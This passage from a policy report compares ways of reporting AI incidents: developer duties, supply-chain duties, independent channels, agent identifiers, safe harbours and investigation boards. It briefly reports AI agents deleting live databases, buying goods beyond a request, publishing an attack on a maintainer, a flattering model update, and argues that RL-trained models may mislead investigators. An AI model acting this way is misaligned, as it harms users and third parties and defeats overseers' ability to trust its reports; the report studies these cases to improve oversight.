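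Naming one responsible party also prevents the "finger-pointing" that Pratt and Tanjaya heard about from AI companies. If the law requires the developer to report, nobody can assume that someone else already has.

Developers may be more candid if they have less to lose by it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that legislation could protect them from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they participate in good faith.

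Developer reporting is limited because a developer can report only what it knows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes the same point about transparency in general. Supporters of developer reporting could reply that the law should make developers search their logs and run complaint channels, as the EU's code of practice partly does. That would help with products that use an API but do little for models on private machines. Complaint channels also wouldn't help a ward doctor who doesn't know which company developed the model.

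### Duties along the supply chain

In their October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. If a hospital runs a downloaded model, only the hospital and its software supplier could know about a bad letter, so a law that requires reports only from the developer will not produce one. Matias and Zhang also think the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to build infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

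People tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Hospitals would probably also complain to the software firm they pay, though they aren't ordinary consumers.

Some evidence suggests that broad reporting duties change behaviour. Wei and Heim describe research on US state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The wording of the laws also mattered, because where a law exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

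A duty to report could burden small firms, so a law could limit it to serious harm and accept a short first report, with details to follow. It could also ask more of the large companies that sit between model developers and applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models publish regular figures on downloads, queries or users, because the developers of open models may struggle to track how their models are used. These figures would help readers interpret incident reports, since 50 incidents among a million users are more worrying than 50 among ten million.

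Shared reporting duties would still depend on companies that obey the law, and someone who uses a downloaded model to spread a computer worm won't report it.

### Channels open to everyone else

Unlike developers, users, victims and researchers usually have no product to protect. According to GovAI, the public learned of this year's incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by breached companies, government evaluators and AI firms themselves. GovAI does not list mandatory reports among these sources.

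Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could appoint an ombudsman to take citizens' reports of harm from AI. As a cheaper start, officials could collect cases from public sources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to run an incident reporting system, partly to catch early warnings of larger harms. The founder of the AI Incident Database argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes when nobody keeps a record of them.

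People's willingness to report may depend on who runs the channel. For example, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, gave the job of running the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

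This success has been hard to copy. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar system for trains, also run by NASA, and some later left. They doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since those companies compete intensely and already guard technical details. AI harm also occurs in many industries, while aviation reporting covers a single industry.

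Outsiders may be the only source of incident reports about agents that run on private machines. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor such an agent, but the people and other agents that interact with it can report what it did. For example, an agent published an article attacking a matplotlib maintainer, who could have reported the article that day without knowing who ran the agent.

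Outsiders who report an incident often can't say which model or version was involved, so an investigator would still need the companies' records. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) also recommends reports from both developers and downstream users, but its three authors all worked on the California report, so it adds little independent support. Under the arrangement the California report gives as an example, a hospital that uses a discharge assistant could report an injury but wouldn't have to.

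### What happened when hospitals had to report

In the United States, rules from 1984 required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report safety incidents. In 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals and similar facilities to address shortcomings in the earlier law.

*Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the current rules for medical devices. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer must generally tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of a death or serious injury, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

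Suppose the discharge assistant counted as a medical device and the missing allergy put the patient in intensive care. The hospital would have to tell the software firm, which would have to tell the FDA. The family doctor who prescribed the penicillin would not have to report anything, because the rules exclude physicians' offices. If the pharmacist stopped the prescription instead, the hospital would not have to report the fault, but the firm would if it knew about the fault and a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.

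These rules would not require anyone to tell the model developer about an incident. A law could add that requirement by following the rule for medical device importers, who must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Application providers would similarly have to report incidents to both the regulator and the developer.

Hospitals miss or fail to report a great deal of harm despite their legal duties. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked hospitals about the harm it had found. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals' own systems had not captured 49% of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture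 Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often didn't regard the event as harm, or said it wasn't standard practice to record it.

That left 94 events that the hospitals had definitely captured. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. So 12 of the 266 events, fewer than one in twenty, reached an outside body.

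The figures cover every kind of patient harm, so the rate for devices could be higher or lower. A legal duty to report may still help, since hospitals reported a third of the 15 events they had to report but only 9% of the rest. However, 15 events are too few for a reliable rate, and part of the gap may exist because those events were more serious. Recording also seems to have improved since 2012, when HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that reporting systems captured about 14% of events, but the newer study also counted events that other surveillance systems had picked up.

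Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Many of those reports presumably began with a hospital, because the rules tell hospitals to report serious injuries to the manufacturer first, so the estimate may understate how much hospitals contribute.

The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 FDA reports on devices with AI and found extensive missing data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* also found that the naming systems for medical devices had no code for AI, so the researchers had to identify the relevant devices partly by hand.

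### Getting word from the ward to the developer

Developers could create a reporting duty by contract, without waiting for a new law. A developer's terms could require a software firm to report any serious injury involving the model within ten days, and to put the same clause in its contracts with hospitals. The developer could enforce this by ending access to the model for firms that hide incidents.

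That power could also discourage firms from reporting. A firm that reports an injury might lose access to the model, as FoloToy did after the teddy bear tests, and a patient's lawyer could use the report in court. The developer could promise not to suspend customers who report promptly unless the danger continues, but a contract can't stop the patient from suing. Developers may not want a reporting clause either, because a customer's report could start their own legal deadlines, so lawmakers might have to require one. For downloaded weights, the clause could go into the licence, but the developer would rarely know who was breaking it.

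Reports would be more useful if everyone filled in the same fields. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components for AI incident reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), an earlier paper from the same centre, drew on reporting systems in other fields. In the hospital case, the ward could describe the harm on a shared form, the firm could add the prompt and software version, and the developer could add the model version.

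More reporters also mean more duplicate reports. US cybersecurity is a cautionary example. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, some of which overlap. A single place to submit reports would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railway accidents and forwards them to the right agency.

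Some duplicate reports are useful because they add details. In the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. A hospital's report and a developer's report on the same bad letter would probably differ more than two reports of the same bird strike.

Poor or fake reports are harder to handle, especially now that AI agents can write convincing ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that linking reports to a verified identity could help, though this would make an open reporting channel less open. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because overly broad criteria have made useful reports hard to find in other fields.

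### Identifying agents and keeping evidence

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history, a unique code called an agent identifier. The code could link to further information, such as who is responsible for the agent. If an agent splits a task among several helpers, the code could connect their actions to the original agent. Existing login tokens work with only one service, so they can't trace an agent across several. GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of agents' actions. If the request to delete PocketOS's data had carried an agent identifier, Railway might have known at once that it came from an agent.

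The main objection is privacy, because a log of everything someone's agent does would reveal a lot about that person, and attackers could use it to choose targets. Chan and colleagues reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and release it only with good reason, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. Criminals could still steal identifying codes or send out agents without them. Services could refuse to deal with unmarked agents, but only if they could tell agents from people and ordinary software.

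Investigators also need records to be kept long enough for them to use. GovAI recommends preservation rules for frontier developers, and these could adopt the default storage period that Ezell and colleagues propose. That period would have to be longer than the usual 30 days to cover harm that appears later.

Keeping logs for longer would mean that more medical details could leak, and small firms would have to pay for the extra storage. Customers could hold the logs, as in the newer designs from OpenAI and Anthropic, and open them only for an investigation. Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately document less, so the law would need to be clear about what companies have to keep.

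### Safe harbours and near misses

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who report in good faith from specified consequences. GovAI proposes trying safe harbours with companies to encourage early and candid reports. For instance, a regulator might agree not to base a fine on a firm's own report of the missing allergy. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

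Critics can fairly object that this protects careless companies. One reply is to protect only the report, so that the patient could still sue over the conduct with the medical record as evidence. Even so, a system designed for learning is poorly suited to punishing companies. Wei and Heim find that few systems in other industries serve both purposes, and suggest that governments may need separate ones.

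Researchers need a different kind of protection, because developers' terms often forbid the tests that would reveal a fault. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation of AI. An attacker might claim to be a researcher, so Bommasani and colleagues want norms on which systems people may test and how much notice they should give the developer before publishing.

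GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses, which are far more common than serious injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Suppose 300 hospitals using the discharge assistant together produce 600 letters a year with missing allergies, and six patients have serious reactions. A rule limited to serious harm would produce at most six reports, probably from six different hospitals. If staff also reported a tenth of the other 594 letters, that would add about 59 reports, and someone would be much more likely to notice the pattern.

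Reading all these reports could be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. AI agents would add many trivial cases. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when the user had only asked it to check prices. The article describes a proposal to require reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons, such as biological weapons, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary. This seems the better starting point for deployers, since a hospital ward that had to report every corrected letter would probably stop using the form. There are few enough frontier developers that requiring them to report near misses looks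 manageable.

### Outside investigators and trade secrets

The Hugging Face breach shows that a report may lead to little further action. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The voluntary investigations were limited and left important questions unanswered. GovAI wants independent investigations, and it wants developers to plan fixes and someone to check that they make them.

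The US National Transportation Safety Board is a possible model. It investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Wei and Heim say this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they gain access to information about the accident.

A similar board for AI would need to be wary of the AI agent's own explanation of an incident, even though the agent would be its main witness. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. Investigators would therefore need logs as well as the agent's explanation. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

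Companies will object that an investigation exposes trade secrets. The software firm's prompt and fine-tuning data may be most of what it has to sell. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can share sensitive material confidentially with the government if the government keeps it secure. But Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A board could keep the prompt secret and still publish the finding that a one-page limit made the assistant leave out allergies.

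### Which answer would have caught each case

The table applies the three answers to the cases described earlier. Under "Developer alone", the developer is assumed to have a duty to search the data it already holds. Under "Supply chain", application providers, deployers and connected services are assumed to have a duty to report serious failures to a regulator. Under "Independent channels", an office is assumed to take reports from anyone and have the staff to act on them. The dates are real, but the other entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

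Most of these cases are known only because an outsider made them public, so the comparison is biased toward independent channels. A fault that a developer found in a customer's product and quietly fixed couldn't appear here. The timing and the reasons are therefore more informative than the number of successes in each column.

| Case | Developer alone | Supply chain | Independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
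| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Missed before release; withdrawn within days, after complaints | Little help, since the known complaints concerned OpenAI's own app | Within days, from users |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Unlikely; a delete command can look routine | Within days, from Replit | By 18 July, when the customer posted about it |
| Kumma bear, November 2025 | Perhaps earlier, if scans had flagged sexual content in a children's toy | Only if FoloToy had tested long conversations or a parent had complained | When PIRG tested it; OpenAI cut off access the day after publication |
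| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer, February 2026 | Only if the agent used a model the developer hosted, and perhaps not then | Unlikely; the agent's operator would have had to report itself | Same day, from the maintainer, possibly without the model's name |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Unlikely; the developer could see the command but not that the data was live | Within a day or so, from PocketOS or Railway | Within ten minutes, when the founder posted about it |
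| Computer worm demonstration, June 2026 | Never from traffic, since the models ran locally | No; a real attacker wouldn't report | On publication, from the researchers |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Late; OpenAI reportedly learned of it after Hugging Face had contained it | Little help, since no customer's product was involved | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
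| Missing allergy with a serious reaction (invented) | Probably never, unless someone told the developer | Within weeks of the hospital linking the reaction to the letter | Whenever the patient or family doctor suspected the letter, which might be never |
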